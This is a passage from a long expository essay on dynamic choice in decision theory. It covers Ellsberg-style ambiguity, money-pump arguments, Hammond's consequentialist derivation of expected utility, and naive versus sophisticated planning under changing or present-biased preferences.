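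This defence relies on seeing a person as a series of selves, each deciding for itself and treating the later ones much like other people. Buchak compares Rhoda before and after the news to two players in a game. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, and together they miss a result that both would have preferred. Most game theorists wouldn't call either player irrational. If we see Rhoda as one agent acting over time, the full strategy is available to her, but then she can also choose resolutely by taking L1 as planned. Briggs does not claim that a resolute Rhoda ends up with a dominated strategy. Buchak therefore thinks her critics need to explain why we should judge the whole strategy as one act while requiring Rhoda to treat her later choice as beyond her control.

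The comparison with two players has a weakness. People usually miss a better joint result because they want different things, but both Rhodas assign the same value to each outcome and have the same attitude to risk. They differ only in what they know. Two expected utility maximisers with the same values would never have this reason to keep information from each other, since the better-informed one would choose as the other would want. Rhoda's conflict with herself therefore comes from the feature that Buchak's theory adds to expected utility theory. The comparison may show that neither self makes a mistake, but it also shows that such preferences can leave a person worse off.

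### Unknown probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. Another is imprecise probabilities, where the agent's evidence doesn't support an exact probability. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic example in 1961. Someone is about to draw a ball from an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or black in an unknown proportion. Hill (2020) sets out four bets on the draw, each with a prize of $10 million.

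| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | red or black | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| g1 | green or black | 2/3 |
| f2 | red | 1/3 |
| g2 | green | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |

Many people prefer g1 to f1 but f2 to g2, each time choosing the bet with the known chance. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

Suppose such a person learns, before choosing, that the ball isn't black. Now f1 and f2 both pay if the ball is red, and g1 and g2 both pay if it is green. If she considers only what can still happen, she must rank f1 and g1 the same way as f2 and g2. But she started with opposite preferences in the two pairs, so at least one of them must change. She knows this before anyone draws the ball.

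Hill attributes such conflicts to how theorists have formalised dynamic consistency, and argues that a better definition would remove them. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) try to show, without using dynamic consistency as a premise, that an ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking agent will pay for something it could have had for free.

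### A money pump with two urns

Their argument works with any two propositions when the evidence about one is clearer than the evidence about the other. Ellsberg's other example, with two urns, is a simple case. Half the balls in the first urn are red and half are black. The second urn also contains red and black balls, but the agent doesn't know how many of each. A ticket pays $100 if the ball drawn from a particular urn is a particular colour. She prefers a red ticket for the first urn to a red ticket for the second, and a black ticket for the first to a black ticket for the second.

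A referee draws a ball from each urn and announces only whether their colours match. If the colours match, the two red tickets pay in the same circumstances, so she is indifferent between them. The same is true of the two black tickets.

If the colours differ, she may now prefer the second urn's red ticket to the first's. In that case, she loses her original preference for the first urn's red ticket whichever announcement she hears.

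The other possibility is that she finds the first urn's red ticket at least as good as the second's. When the colours differ, each urn's red ticket pays exactly when the other urn's black ticket does, so she must find the second urn's black ticket at least as good as the first's. In this case, she loses her original preference between the black tickets whichever announcement she hears.

Either way, there is a pair of tickets where she prefers one now but knows that she will find the other at least as good after the announcement, whatever the referee says. Suppose these are the red tickets, and that she would now pay up to $3 to have the first urn's ticket instead of the second's. She already holds the first urn's ticket, with a $1 fee due at the end. The game then goes as follows:

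1. She can pay another $1 to leave with her ticket before the announcement.
2. If she stays, the referee announces whether the colours match.
3. She can then keep her ticket and pay the $1 fee, or exchange it for the second urn's red ticket, which has no fee.

After either announcement, she would make the exchange, because it is free and the second urn's ticket is then at least as good. She foresees this, but at the start she ranks the second urn's ticket below the first urn's ticket with $2 in fees, so she pays the extra dollar and leaves. Like Rhoda, she gives something up to avoid hearing news, since she could have kept the same ticket without paying the extra dollar by turning down both offers.

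Without the $1 fee on her original ticket, she might be indifferent between the tickets after the announcement, and we couldn't predict that she would exchange them.

Elga and Gustafsson assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive before and after the news, that her ranking of outcomes doesn't change, and that she knows all this and understands the game. They also assume that a small enough fee won't cancel out a strict preference. This assumption excludes people who use ambiguity only to break ties, who behave like some expected utility maximisers. They also require that once she has learned something, she compares bets only by what they pay in the cases that are still possible. For example, if she has two lottery tickets and learns that the winning number is 5 or 18, she should ignore what the tickets would have paid on 200.

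Earlier arguments against ambiguity aversion relied on further assumptions. Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 result used a strong form of backward induction, solving a decision tree from its last choices to its first. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2009 that naive choosers can end up with dominated results, but thought that sophisticated choosers avoid them. Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton's 1993 argument used a modified version of Savage's axioms, which some ambiguity theorists reject.

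Full backward induction assumes that the agent will choose rationally at every node, including nodes she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Critics ask why anyone should expect an agent to be rational just after she has acted irrationally. Elga and Gustafsson avoid this objection with a proof by contradiction. Suppose it is rational for the agent to stay for the announcement. She then reaches the last choice without having done anything irrational, so she can expect to choose rationally there and exchange her ticket. But if staying leads to the exchange, she should have paid to leave, which contradicts the supposition. She still has to reason backwards from the last choice, but the proof never relies on what she would do after choosing irrationally.

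A slightly different game leaves a naive chooser worse off. She starts with the second urn's red ticket plus a small bonus. She pays a fee to trade this for the first urn's ticket, which she plans to keep. After the announcement, she trades again for the second urn's ticket without the bonus.

Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that a money pump doesn't prove preferences irrational without further argument. Critics dispute whether being exploitable is a sign of irrationality, and showing that the preferences are irrational also requires an alternative set that can't be exploited.

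### Risks already borne

In the examples of the switch, the offer to Rhoda and the two urns, the agent ranks what remains after a chance event as if the other results had never been possible. Hammond's theorem in support of expected utility uses a similar assumption. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects this assumption for agents who violate Independence.

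For such an agent, the value of a gamble depends partly on what else might have happened. Once the die lands, she no longer faces the risk of ending the game at noon, but she has already borne it. Machina treats that risk as something she has consumed. A person who had curry for lunch may not want it again for dinner, and no one would call her inconsistent. In the same way, a risk that an agent has already borne can affect which risks she wants to take next.

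More exactly, suppose that she reached the present node with probability $p$, and let $K$ be the gamble she would have faced otherwise. She now prefers gamble $G$ to gamble $G'$ if, at the start, she preferred

$$pG + (1-p)K \quad \text{to} \quad pG' + (1-p)K$$

In the game with the switch, $p$ is 0.34 and $K$ is winning nothing, so at 12:05 the player is still comparing C with D and leaves the switch at X. She has paid one penny for the gamble she wanted, and no one can get a second penny from her. The holder of the first urn's ticket likewise keeps it after the announcement, so she has no reason to pay to leave early. Insisting that either of them start afresh assumes that preferences are separable, but their original preferences violate separability. On Machina's view, the argument therefore begs the question. The player also does not need to be resolute, because her later preferences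 agree with her plan.

Machina's example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it directly to either. After the toss, the loser points out that the mother still prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child herself, and asks for another toss. The mother can reasonably refuse, because that child has already had a fair chance.

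But the mother's case also has a simpler explanation. Getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it as a favour, so an expected utility maximiser could behave as she does. The player at the switch has no such reason. Her 66% risk of losing at noon wasn't a way of being fair to anyone, and the $2,400 is worth the same to her whether or not she took that risk.

Machina's reply also makes the right choice depend on history, as it did for the farmer who still counted rice. Someone with the same Allais preferences who arrives at 12:05, without having faced the first roll, takes the certain $2,400, while a player who faced it takes the gamble. A player who forgot whether she had faced the first roll couldn't work out which option she preferred.

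Planning also becomes harder. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024) point out that an agent can solve a large problem piece by piece when its preferences are dynamically consistent and ignore what might have happened earlier but didn't. They found that one popular model of ambiguity aversion combines these two properties in fewer situations than one might hope. If the agent gives up the second property, as Machina suggests, it can't assign a value to a later part of the decision tree without also considering what might have happened earlier. Buchak concedes that her theory similarly makes ordinary decisions harder to simplify.

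The reply may even undermine the preferences it is meant to defend. Border and Segal (1994) prove in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* that, on Machina's definition, an agent with smoothly varying preferences will behave almost exactly like an expected utility maximiser after an improbable event. When the event's probability $p$ is tiny, exchanging one gamble for another after it barely changes the original gamble as a whole. Smooth preferences are nearly linear in the probabilities over such small changes, and linearity is what expected utility requires.

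Suppose the first die had a million sides and the game continued only if it showed 1. An agent with the first risk function above, $r(p) = (p + p^2)/2$, would then rank the gambles that follow almost exactly by their expected dollar value. At 12:05 she would choose A, which has an expected value of about $2,426, over a guaranteed $2,400.

Most people reach any given choice through a long series of unlikely events. If all these events count as risks already borne, people who follow Machina's rule should hardly ever show the Allais pattern. To avoid this result, they would have to count only some past risks, such as those in the current game. They would then need to say where a game begins. If the player decides at 12:05 that a new game has started, she will pay the second penny after all.

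## Why expected utility theory advises against having such preferences

Many people whose preferences reverse can't follow the advice to maximise expected utility, because their preferences don't give them any utilities to maximise. A decision theorist can instead tell them that rational people don't have such preferences. She has two main arguments for this, one about behaviour in decision trees and the other about exploitation.

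### Utilities that come from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's preferences, rather than treating them as amounts of satisfaction that she looks up before choosing. The traveller's utility for Bangkok, for example, came from her indifference between Bangkok and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. Their theorem guarantees that such utilities exist and fit together if her preferences obey the axioms. In that case she already maximises expected utility, even if she has never heard of it. If her preferences break the axioms, no set of utilities matches all of them, so she can't choose an act by maximising expected utility.

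Jay prefers job A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utilities can represent these preferences, because each of the three numbers would have to be larger than the next, all the way round the circle. He can repair his preferences by reversing any one of them. A comes out best if he reverses his preference between C and A, B if he reverses the one between A and B, and C if he reverses the one between B and C. The axioms don't favour any of these repairs. Similarly, if someone believes that today is Sunday, that the shop never opens on Sundays and that the shop is open today, logic shows that at least one of the beliefs is false, but not which. Hammond complains in *Rationality in Economics* that rationality in decision theory has become little more than a test of structural consistency, which at the very least needs supplementing.

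An agent whose ranking depends on the menu has the same difficulty. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, points out that the concept of utility rests on menu independence, the assumption that each option has a value that doesn't depend on what else is available. He accepts that this assumption is unreasonable in some classic examples, but says that in those cases preference has no clear meaning and standard optimisation isn't possible.

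A theorist could advise the farmer who minimised her largest regret to estimate the probability $p$ of a dry summer and treat her payoffs as utilities. The expected utilities are then $6-3p$ for maize, $2+6p$ for sorghum and $12-12p$ for rice. Maize beats rice only if $p$ is above 2/3, and it beats sorghum only if $p$ is below 4/9, so maize is never the best of the three. If yields scale with area, she can see that maize is a poor choice without estimating $p$, because a field planted half with rice and half with sorghum would yield 4 in a dry summer and 7 in a wet one, while maize would yield 3 and 6.

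This advice is useful because she planned to plant maize. But to follow it, she would have to replace her way of ranking crops. As long as she has no view about $p$ and ranks crops by their largest regret, the theory doesn't identify a best crop for her.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

An agent may reasonably ask why it should accept the axioms in the first place. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, tried to derive them from more basic conditions on behaviour. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives a shorter account of the argument. He doesn't assume that the agent has a preference ordering. He starts with a rule that marks at least one branch as acceptable at every choice node, and he requires three things of it:

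- The rule must cover every finite decision tree that anyone could build from the outcomes in question. Hammond calls this unrestricted domain.
- At any node, the rule must mark the same branches whether we treat the node as part of a larger tree or as the start of a new one. Hammond calls this consistency.
- If the agent can reach the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, in two different trees, acceptable choices must lead to the same results in both. Hammond calls this consequentialism.

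The consistency condition is a version of separability, since the agent must ignore any part of the tree it can no longer reach. Gustafsson (2022) relies on the same principle in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Hammond considers it almost a tautology, because an agent at a node faces only the rest of the tree, so an earlier recommendation for that node has no force unless the new one agrees with it. If an earlier resolution matters to the agent, Hammond would include keeping or breaking it in the description of the outcomes.

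The condition therefore doesn't require anyone to stick to a plan. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) explains that an agent's actual behaviour at a node isn't settled until the agent chooses there. If a theory describes only actual behaviour, it includes no separate plan that the behaviour could contradict.

A preference ordering follows from these conditions in two steps, both using a tree from the earlier argument about abandoned plans. Suppose $x$ is acceptable from menu $M$, and $N$ is a smaller menu that contains $x$. At node 1, the agent can take any option in $M$ that is not in $N$, or go on to node 2, where the menu is $N$. It can reach everything in $M$, so by consequentialism some acceptable path must lead to $x$. That path goes through node 2, so $x$ must be acceptable there. By separability, the agent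 chooses at node 2 as if $N$ were the only menu it had ever faced. So $x$ is acceptable from $N$, as contraction consistency requires.

Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are both acceptable from $N$, and that $y$ is acceptable from $M$. Since $y$ is acceptable from $M$, the agent may go on to node 2, where it may take $x$ instead of $y$. By consequentialism, $x$ must then be acceptable from $M$ too. A rule that passes both of these tests on every finite menu always selects the highest-ranked options in a single complete and transitive ordering.

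Chance nodes add Independence. Suppose a tree begins with a chance event. With probability $p$ the agent gets to choose between gambles $G$ and $G'$, and otherwise it gets $K$. By separability, it chooses between $G$ and $G'$ as if the chance event had never been part of the tree. But seen from the start, its options are

$$pG + (1-p)K \quad \text{and} \quad pG' + (1-p)K$$

By consequentialism, the agent must make the same choice between these mixtures when someone offers them directly. It therefore ranks the mixtures as it ranks $G$ and $G'$.

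To derive expected utility, Hammond adds a continuity condition. If a choice is acceptable at probabilities as close as we like to the true ones, it must be acceptable at the true ones. Without this condition, an agent could rank gambles by their chance of the best outcome and consider the other outcomes only to break ties. Such an agent would obey Independence, but no utility function would represent its preferences.

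### Which condition to give up

The theorem shows that an agent that breaks the axioms must also break at least one of Hammond's conditions. The farmer who forgets about rice at planting time violates consequentialism, because her crop depends on whether she chooses all at once or in stages. If she still takes rice into account, she violates separability instead. The player with Allais preferences at the switch likewise violates one condition or the other.

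Wakker lists the main responses from theorists who want to keep such preferences. Karni and Safra accept sophisticated choice, so the order in which decisions come up can affect where the agent ends up. Machina and McClennen give up separability. Grant, Kajii and Polak deny that a two-stage gamble must be worth the same as a single-stage gamble with the same overall chances. Each response has a drawback, but none is obviously absurd, so Hammond's argument is only as strong as the case for keeping all of his conditions together.

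How much consequentialism demands depends on what counts as part of an outcome. Sen objected that a person might have reasons for acting that no list of outcomes captures. Hammond replies that we can extend the outcomes until they include everything relevant. If they include rudeness, for example, the guest who won't take the last apple satisfies the condition. Hammond admits that extending outcomes this way can turn the condition into a tautology, and he would rather argue about what outcomes should include.

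The potential addict is a harder case. Before taking the drug she would choose to stop, and afterwards she would choose to carry on, even though the same two outcomes are available. Hammond's rule gives one answer for each decision tree, so it can't permit both choices unless the outcomes differ. His conditions rule out her pattern of choices but don't show which of her two rankings is at fault.

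### The money pump

The other main defence of the axioms is the argument that people who break them can lose money for nothing. Gustafsson describes a money-pump argument as one in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free. He adds that the agent must know in advance what offers are coming, because losing to someone better informed needn't be a sign of irrationality. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original example in 1955. It doesn't meet that requirement, but it shows how the cycle works.

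An academic has an offer of a full professorship at \$5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at \$6,000 because it pays much more, so he gives the dean \$20 to change the contract. He prefers an associate professorship at \$5,500 to that, since it is more prestigious for only slightly less money, so he pays another \$20. By the same reasoning, he prefers the full professorship at \$5,000 to the associate one, and he pays a third time. He now has the contract he started with and \$60 less. He still prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, so the dean can repeat the same three trades.

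He can't easily avoid the worse outcome by refusing to pay for trades. If he prefers one contract to another, he should be willing to give up some amount, however small, to get it. He could refuse every payment only if none of his preferences were worth anything to him.

The academic considers each trade separately. A naive chooser would instead aim for their favourite outcome, but someone with cyclic preferences has no favourite. Gustafsson therefore considers a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if the agent prefers some other option to it and to everything the agent likes less than the excluded option. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the last trade costs money. The academic can then end up with the full professorship without paying, the full professorship after paying, the associate post or the assistant post. The rule excludes only the full professorship after paying.

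He may therefore plan on the associate post and make the first two trades. By the last offer, he can no longer have the full professorship for free. He would rather pay for it than stay with the associate post, so he pays. The associate post was acceptable when he had four options but isn't now that he has two. His tastes haven't changed, but his cyclic preferences have led him to violate contraction consistency.

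If he knew about all three offers, he could stop after the first trade and keep the assistant post, but Gustafsson constructs other series of offers that lead even people with foresight to a worse outcome. Gustafsson believes that arguments of this kind support completeness, transitivity and Independence, and that a similar argument supports continuity. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for Independence assumes both, so someone who rejects the case for completeness can resist the rest.

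### Losses without an exploiter

Cyclic preferences can do harm even when no one is trying to exploit them. Quinn's man with the electrical device prefers every setting to the one below it, because he gets \$10,000 for a difference he can't feel, but he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. If his preferences were transitive and he still preferred 0 to 1,000, there would be at least one step he would rather not take.

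Suppose avoiding the discomfort at setting $s$ were worth $20s^2$ dollars to him. Moving up would be worthwhile until he reached setting 250, where he would be \$1.25 million better off than at the start. He would refuse to go to 251 because avoiding the extra discomfort would be worth \$10,020 to him, more than the \$10,000 he would be paid. Yet he can't feel any difference between 250 and 251. An expected utility theorist can reply that the pain at setting 1,000 builds up over the steps, so at least some of them must make things worse even though he doesn't notice.

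Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the man's problem has a different source. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they consider his aim of avoiding severe pain vague, like the aim of writing a good book. A writer could skip any particular hour of work and still write the book, and she would often rather do something else. But if she skipped every such hour, she would never finish. On their view, she is sometimes permitted to work on the book even when something else would be better at that moment, and she must use this permission often enough. The man with the device can likewise refuse a step he would prefer to take. He has to stop at some tolerable setting, but there needn't be one exact setting at which he must stop.

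This gives him a way out without new preferences, but less guidance than a utility function would. He knows that he must stop in time, though at each setting he may go on. With an ordering, he would know exactly where to stop, but he would have to care about differences he can't detect.

Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice Isaac and then turns back, has gaps in his preferences rather than a cycle. He satisfies contraction consistency but violates the other condition that follows from Hammond's tree. At the mountain, turning back and sacrificing Isaac are both acceptable, and from home, sacrificing Isaac is acceptable. The condition then implies that setting out and turning back is also acceptable from home, but it isn't, because staying at home is better.

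*Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) summarises Hammond's theorem. In a reply, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that the theorem shows only that we can describe an agent's behaviour as if its preferences were complete, not that the agent should have complete preferences when comparing its options. Abraham would have to change only his behaviour to satisfy Hammond's conditions. He could adopt a ranking arbitrarily and act on it everywhere, while still believing that neither obedience nor his son's life outweighs the other.

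The academic, the man with the device and Abraham never reverse their ranking of any two options. The axioms therefore rule out many stable preferences as well as unstable ones.

Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, doubts that money pumps can support the theory for agents regardless of what they care about. The theory requires an outcome to include everything that matters to the agent, but a money pump needs the same outcome to appear at several places in a decision tree. If the academic cares about never having bribed a dean, getting his contract back doesn't return him to the outcome he started with. Hammond's requirement that the rule cover every possible tree faces a similar problem, because it lets a theorist put any outcome at the end of any branch.

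Schwarz suggests a possible repair, which is to test decision rules on an imaginary agent that cares only about money. A rule that leads this agent into avoidable losses can't be the correct general rule for turning beliefs and desires into choices. Expected utility theory would then be the simplest general rule that passes the test. Schwarz offers this only as a sketch, and it would give us a reason to prefer the theory rather than a proof of it.

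### Whether avoidance is the only advice

If we accept the axioms, expected utility theory can only advise a person with unstable preferences to have different ones when her ranking depends on the menu, because she has no utility function that a theorist could use to give her other advice. The same is true for people with cyclic preferences, and for people with Allais preferences whose ranking of gambles violates Independence.

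Many people whose preferences change with time can still satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory at each moment. For example, a commuter who wants to cycle each morning and wants a taxi each evening can satisfy every axiom at both times. In the morning, she has a definite utility for each outcome and can treat her evening choice as an event to predict, like the weather.

In the morning, she thinks cycling home is as good as taking a taxi for £5. Let $r$ be the chance that she will give in and pay £20 for a taxi in the evening, and suppose that her utility is proportional to money. If she doesn't book, her expected cost is $5(1-r) + 20r = 5 + 15r$. Booking costs £12, so she should book when $r$ is above 7/15, or about 47%. She can use this calculation to decide what to do given the preferences she has, without having to stop wanting a taxi in the evening.

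The gardener with present bias can reason in the same way. Once she predicts that she will keep putting off the weeding until day 10, she should do it now, even by her present, biased ranking.

A naive chooser can therefore satisfy the axioms at every moment and still end up badly, because its decision tree leaves out its own change of preference. Hammond uses the story of Odysseus and the sirens to argue more generally that an agent whose tree omits important possibilities can maximise expected utility within that tree and still make a disastrous choice. The naive commuter makes this mistake about her own evening choice.

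Expected utility theory can even recommend acquiring irrational preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story by Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and starts begging the robber to shoot the children he loves. Threats are now useless, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was the man's best option according to the utilities he had before he took it.

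Under expected utility theory, a change of preference over time is therefore not a fault in itself, and whether to avoid it depends on the circumstances. The potential addict, for example, has reason to refuse the drug only if the risk of addiction is high enough.

Foresight can also help people with menu-dependent preferences, but they have to get their ranking from something other than expected utility theory. If the farmer predicts that she will plant sorghum once rice is no longer available, she orders rice now because she ranks it above sorghum. That ranking comes from her own rule of minimising regret.

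### When people cannot choose their preferences

The farmer could probably give up minimax regret if someone persuaded her that it was a bad rule. Savage's car buyer dropped his preference for the radio as soon as he thought about it. But the office workers who ordered fruit and took chocolate can't simply decide not to want chocolate next Thursday, so advice to have other preferences is of limited use to them, even if it is correct.

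People can sometimes change their preferences indirectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Nozick's suggestion that an action can have symbolic utility, which comes from what it stands for as well as from what it causes. The man with the device might see one more step as standing for every later step. He would then associate the next setting with terrible pain and no longer want to move up. This could break his cycle of preferences, but only if he really forms the association, which he may not be able to control.

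Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks whether people need to satisfy the axioms at all. Many decision theorists present them as requirements of instrumental rationality, which means taking the best means to one's ends. Thoma argues that these theorists confuse two standards for judging whether someone has done so. One is the person's preferences between complete outcomes, such as the academic's three contracts, and the other is the more basic desires behind those preferences, such as those for money and prestige.

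According to Thoma, the money-pump argument fails if preferences between outcomes are the standard. The academic's \$60 loss looks irrational because he has a more basic desire for money. But if basic desires are the standard, he can protect his money without giving up his cyclic preferences. He could refuse to act on one of them at a crucial moment, or change it briefly and then change it back. Thoma thinks only someone who also wants stable dispositions to choose across different times and situations has a reason to reject these alternatives. She reaches a similar conclusion about Independence.

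On this view, the axioms are advice for people who want to be steady. That seems to fit the woman who keeps failing to save for retirement, since she wants to be someone who carries out her plans. It may not fit the person who came to love jazz and is glad her tastes changed. Thoma explains who has a reason to follow the advice, but wanting to be steady doesn't make anyone steady, so the woman who can't save still has to find a way to follow it.

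Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, tries to extend expected utility theory to people who fall short of its ideal. The usual theorems derive a person's probabilities from her preferences only if all those preferences are rational. Taken literally, this means that someone with a single irrational preference has no probabilities, which would make it hard to correct anyone's choices. In Neth's example, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and given her utilities and her probabilities for the weather, taking it has an expected utility of −1.5 and leaving it has −1. We can advise her to leave it at home even if she currently prefers to take it.

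Neth's solution starts with comparisons between bets on the same prize. If someone is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if it is sunny, she considers rain and sunshine equally likely. Neth shows that, under some minimal conditions, enough of these comparisons determine all her probabilities, even when many of her other preferences are irrational. This would help someone who has clear aims but ranks complicated gambles badly. It helps less when her ranking of the outcomes themselves is unstable, because the umbrella calculation also needs utilities, which better probabilities don't supply.

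Another part of Neth's work applies more directly to people who can't rely on their future selves. Standard theory implies that free information is always worth having before a decision. But Neth prefers not to know students' names when grading their papers, because a name might make him give too much weight to a student's earlier marks. People can be right to refuse information if they aren't sure they will react to it properly. Rhoda also refused free information, but because of her attitude to risk, whereas Neth's grader may have orthodox preferences and only doubt his own future judgement. Neth argues that such doubts can lead a reasonable person into a series of choices that together guarantee a loss, so a sure loss doesn't always show that someone is irrational.

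In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew suggests that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. Suppose a man of 25 is buying a home that he will be unable to sell for decades. He now gives a flat in the city a utility of 10 and a house in a village 4. He knows that by the age of 40 he will give the house 10 and the flat 2, wherever he has lived in the meantime. If his later self has weight $w$ and his present self has weight $1-w$, the weighted average is $10-8w$ for the flat and $4+6w$ for the house. He should buy the house if $w$ is above 3/7, or about 43%.

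Unlike the axioms alone, this proposal gives him a way to choose between two conflicting rankings, but he first has to put both selves' utilities on a common scale. Each self's preferences fix its utilities only up to an arbitrary choice of zero and unit, so we could double all the later self's figures and still describe his later preferences correctly. He would then choose the village whenever $w$ was above about 27%. He needs a further reason to think that a utility of 10 means as much to one self as to the other.

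He also has to choose weights that don't shift as he gets older. Suppose he always gives 60% of the weight to whichever self is choosing and 40% to the other. At 25, the city scores 6.8 and the village 6.4, so he buys the flat. At 40, the city scores 5.2 and the village 7.6, and he wishes he had bought the house. Averaging brings his scores at the two ages closer together, but his ranking still reverses.

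## Planning around one's own later choices

A person who can't stop her preferences from changing can still plan for the change. Before she takes the drug, the potential addict can treat what she will want at node 2 as a fact about her situation and work out which outcomes she can still reach. A sophisticated chooser does this at every node.

### Working back from the last choice

The method is backward induction:

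1. Go to the last choice node on each branch and predict what the agent will choose there, using the preferences it will have at that node.
2. Delete every option the agent won't choose.
3. Move back one choice and repeat, comparing only what is left, until you reach the first node.

Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, describe planning around one's own later choices as optimising under constraints. At each date the agent does what it then likes best, taking its later actions as fixed. A naive chooser solves the same problem without those constraints. The two choosers always agree at the last choice, because there are no later actions to predict, but they can differ at any earlier one.

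At node 2, the potential addict will prefer carrying on (b) to stopping (a), so she rules out a. She therefore refuses the drug at node 1, because taking it would lead to b, which is worth 0 to her now, while refusing it leads to c, which is worth 6.

If someone could remove b in advance, taking the drug would lead to a, which is worth 10. She would give up as much as 4 units for this. If there is only a chance $q$ that the drug will change her ranking, removing b is worth

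$$10 - \max\big(6,\ 10(1-q)\big)$$

which is still 4 when $q$ is at least 0.4 but only 1 when $q$ is 0.1. A naive chooser would pay nothing, because she already expects to stop in time.

Her willingness to pay also shows that she has foresight. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, defines sophistication by how a person ranks whole decision trees. A sophisticated chooser doesn't mind losing an option that she would never take. The drug user would pay to have b removed, but she wouldn't care if someone removed a, even though a is her favourite outcome. Economists often describe such a person as a series of selves playing a game against each other. Siniscalchi's definition lets them identify sophistication from her preferences at the start, without assuming several selves.

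### Ropes and penalties

Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he has worked through his decision tree in the same way. He will still want to go to the sirens when he hears them, but the rope will stop him, so that later preference no longer affects where he ends up.

Precommitment can also work through a penalty. Suppose that at node 2 the drug user will value carrying on at 8 and stopping at 5. If she has promised that she will give a friend something worth more than 3 units to her if she carries on, she will stop and keep it. An effective penalty can therefore burden her less than a physical restraint such as a rope. But the friend must be able to find out what she did and be willing to collect.

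In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen regards such methods as second best. He considers groups whose members would all gain from following shared rules. If members see no reason to follow a rule when they could gain by breaking it, they have to rely on precommitment and threats, which use up scarce resources and only partly bring behaviour into line with the rules.

Both complaints also apply to a single person. Ulysses gets home with a utility of 0.9, though the same ship on the same course could have brought him home untied with a utility of 1. The drug user's friend can't watch her all the time. But calling these outcomes second best assumes that the best one was available. A sophisticated Ulysses would say it wasn't, because he would not have sailed past the island untied.

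Refusing information can be a form of precommitment too. Critics of sophisticated choice find it paradoxical that someone like Rhoda turns down free information. Siniscalchi replies that by refusing it, she also limits what she can do later.

### Ties

Backward induction gives no clear prediction when the agent will be indifferent at a later node. Suppose the drug would leave the user indifferent between stopping and carrying on. She should take it if she expects to stop and refuse it if she expects to carry on.

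Strotz's consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan one will actually follow, settles this tie. At node 2 the drug user would be willing to follow either plan, so she can count on following the one she now prefers, and she takes the drug. Siniscalchi explains that in longer trees, the preferences at the node immediately before the tie determine which plan is followed.

Siniscalchi calls this rule optimistic, and it makes her plans fragile. Taking the drug is worth 10 to her if she will be indifferent at node 2, but 0 if she will even slightly prefer carrying on. Someone who can't predict her later feelings that precisely would be unwise to rely on being indifferent.

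The definition of sophistication has to leave ties to a separate rule, because it is supposed to cover people with the usual preferences in Ellsberg's example, who bet on the colours whose chances they know. Siniscalchi shows that building the rule into the definition would rule out those preferences in nearly all the standard models.

### Four Saturdays

Foresight helps the drug user and Ulysses, but it can make a person worse off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) show this in *Doing It Now or Later* with two stories about someone with present bias ($\beta = 0.5$). The local cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next week, a great one the week after, and the best on the fourth Saturday. She values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13.

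In the first story, she has to spend one of these Saturdays writing a report, and she will miss that day's film. The report is equally useful whenever she writes it, so she only has to compare the films she would miss. She counts today's film at its full value and any later film at half.

| Saturday | Cost of writing today | Naive: lowest later cost, halved | Naive choice | Sophisticated: cost when she would otherwise write, halved | Sophisticated choice |
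|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | wait | 2.5 | wait |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | wait | 6.5 | write |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | wait | 6.5 | wait |
| 4 | 13 | – | write | – | write |

The naive chooser always expects to write the report next week, and she ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated chooser works backward from the final Saturday. She sees that she would put the report off again on the third Saturday and so miss the best film, so she writes it on the second. She can put it off on the first Saturday because she knows she will write it a week later. Without present bias, she would have written it on the first Saturday and missed only the mediocre film.

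In the second story there is no report. She has a voucher for one film and can't afford to pay for another. Here, seeing the film is an immediate reward.

| Saturday | Value of going today | Naive: best later film, halved | Naive choice | Sophisticated: film she would otherwise see, halved | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | wait | 2.5 | go |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | wait | 4 | go |
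| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | go | 6.5 | go |
| 4 | 13 | – | go | – | go |

The naive chooser plans to wait for the best film but gives in a week early and sees the great one. The sophisticated chooser knows that she would give in on the third Saturday. That makes waiting less attractive on the second Saturday, so she would give in then too. Knowing this, she uses the voucher on the first Saturday and sees the mediocre film.

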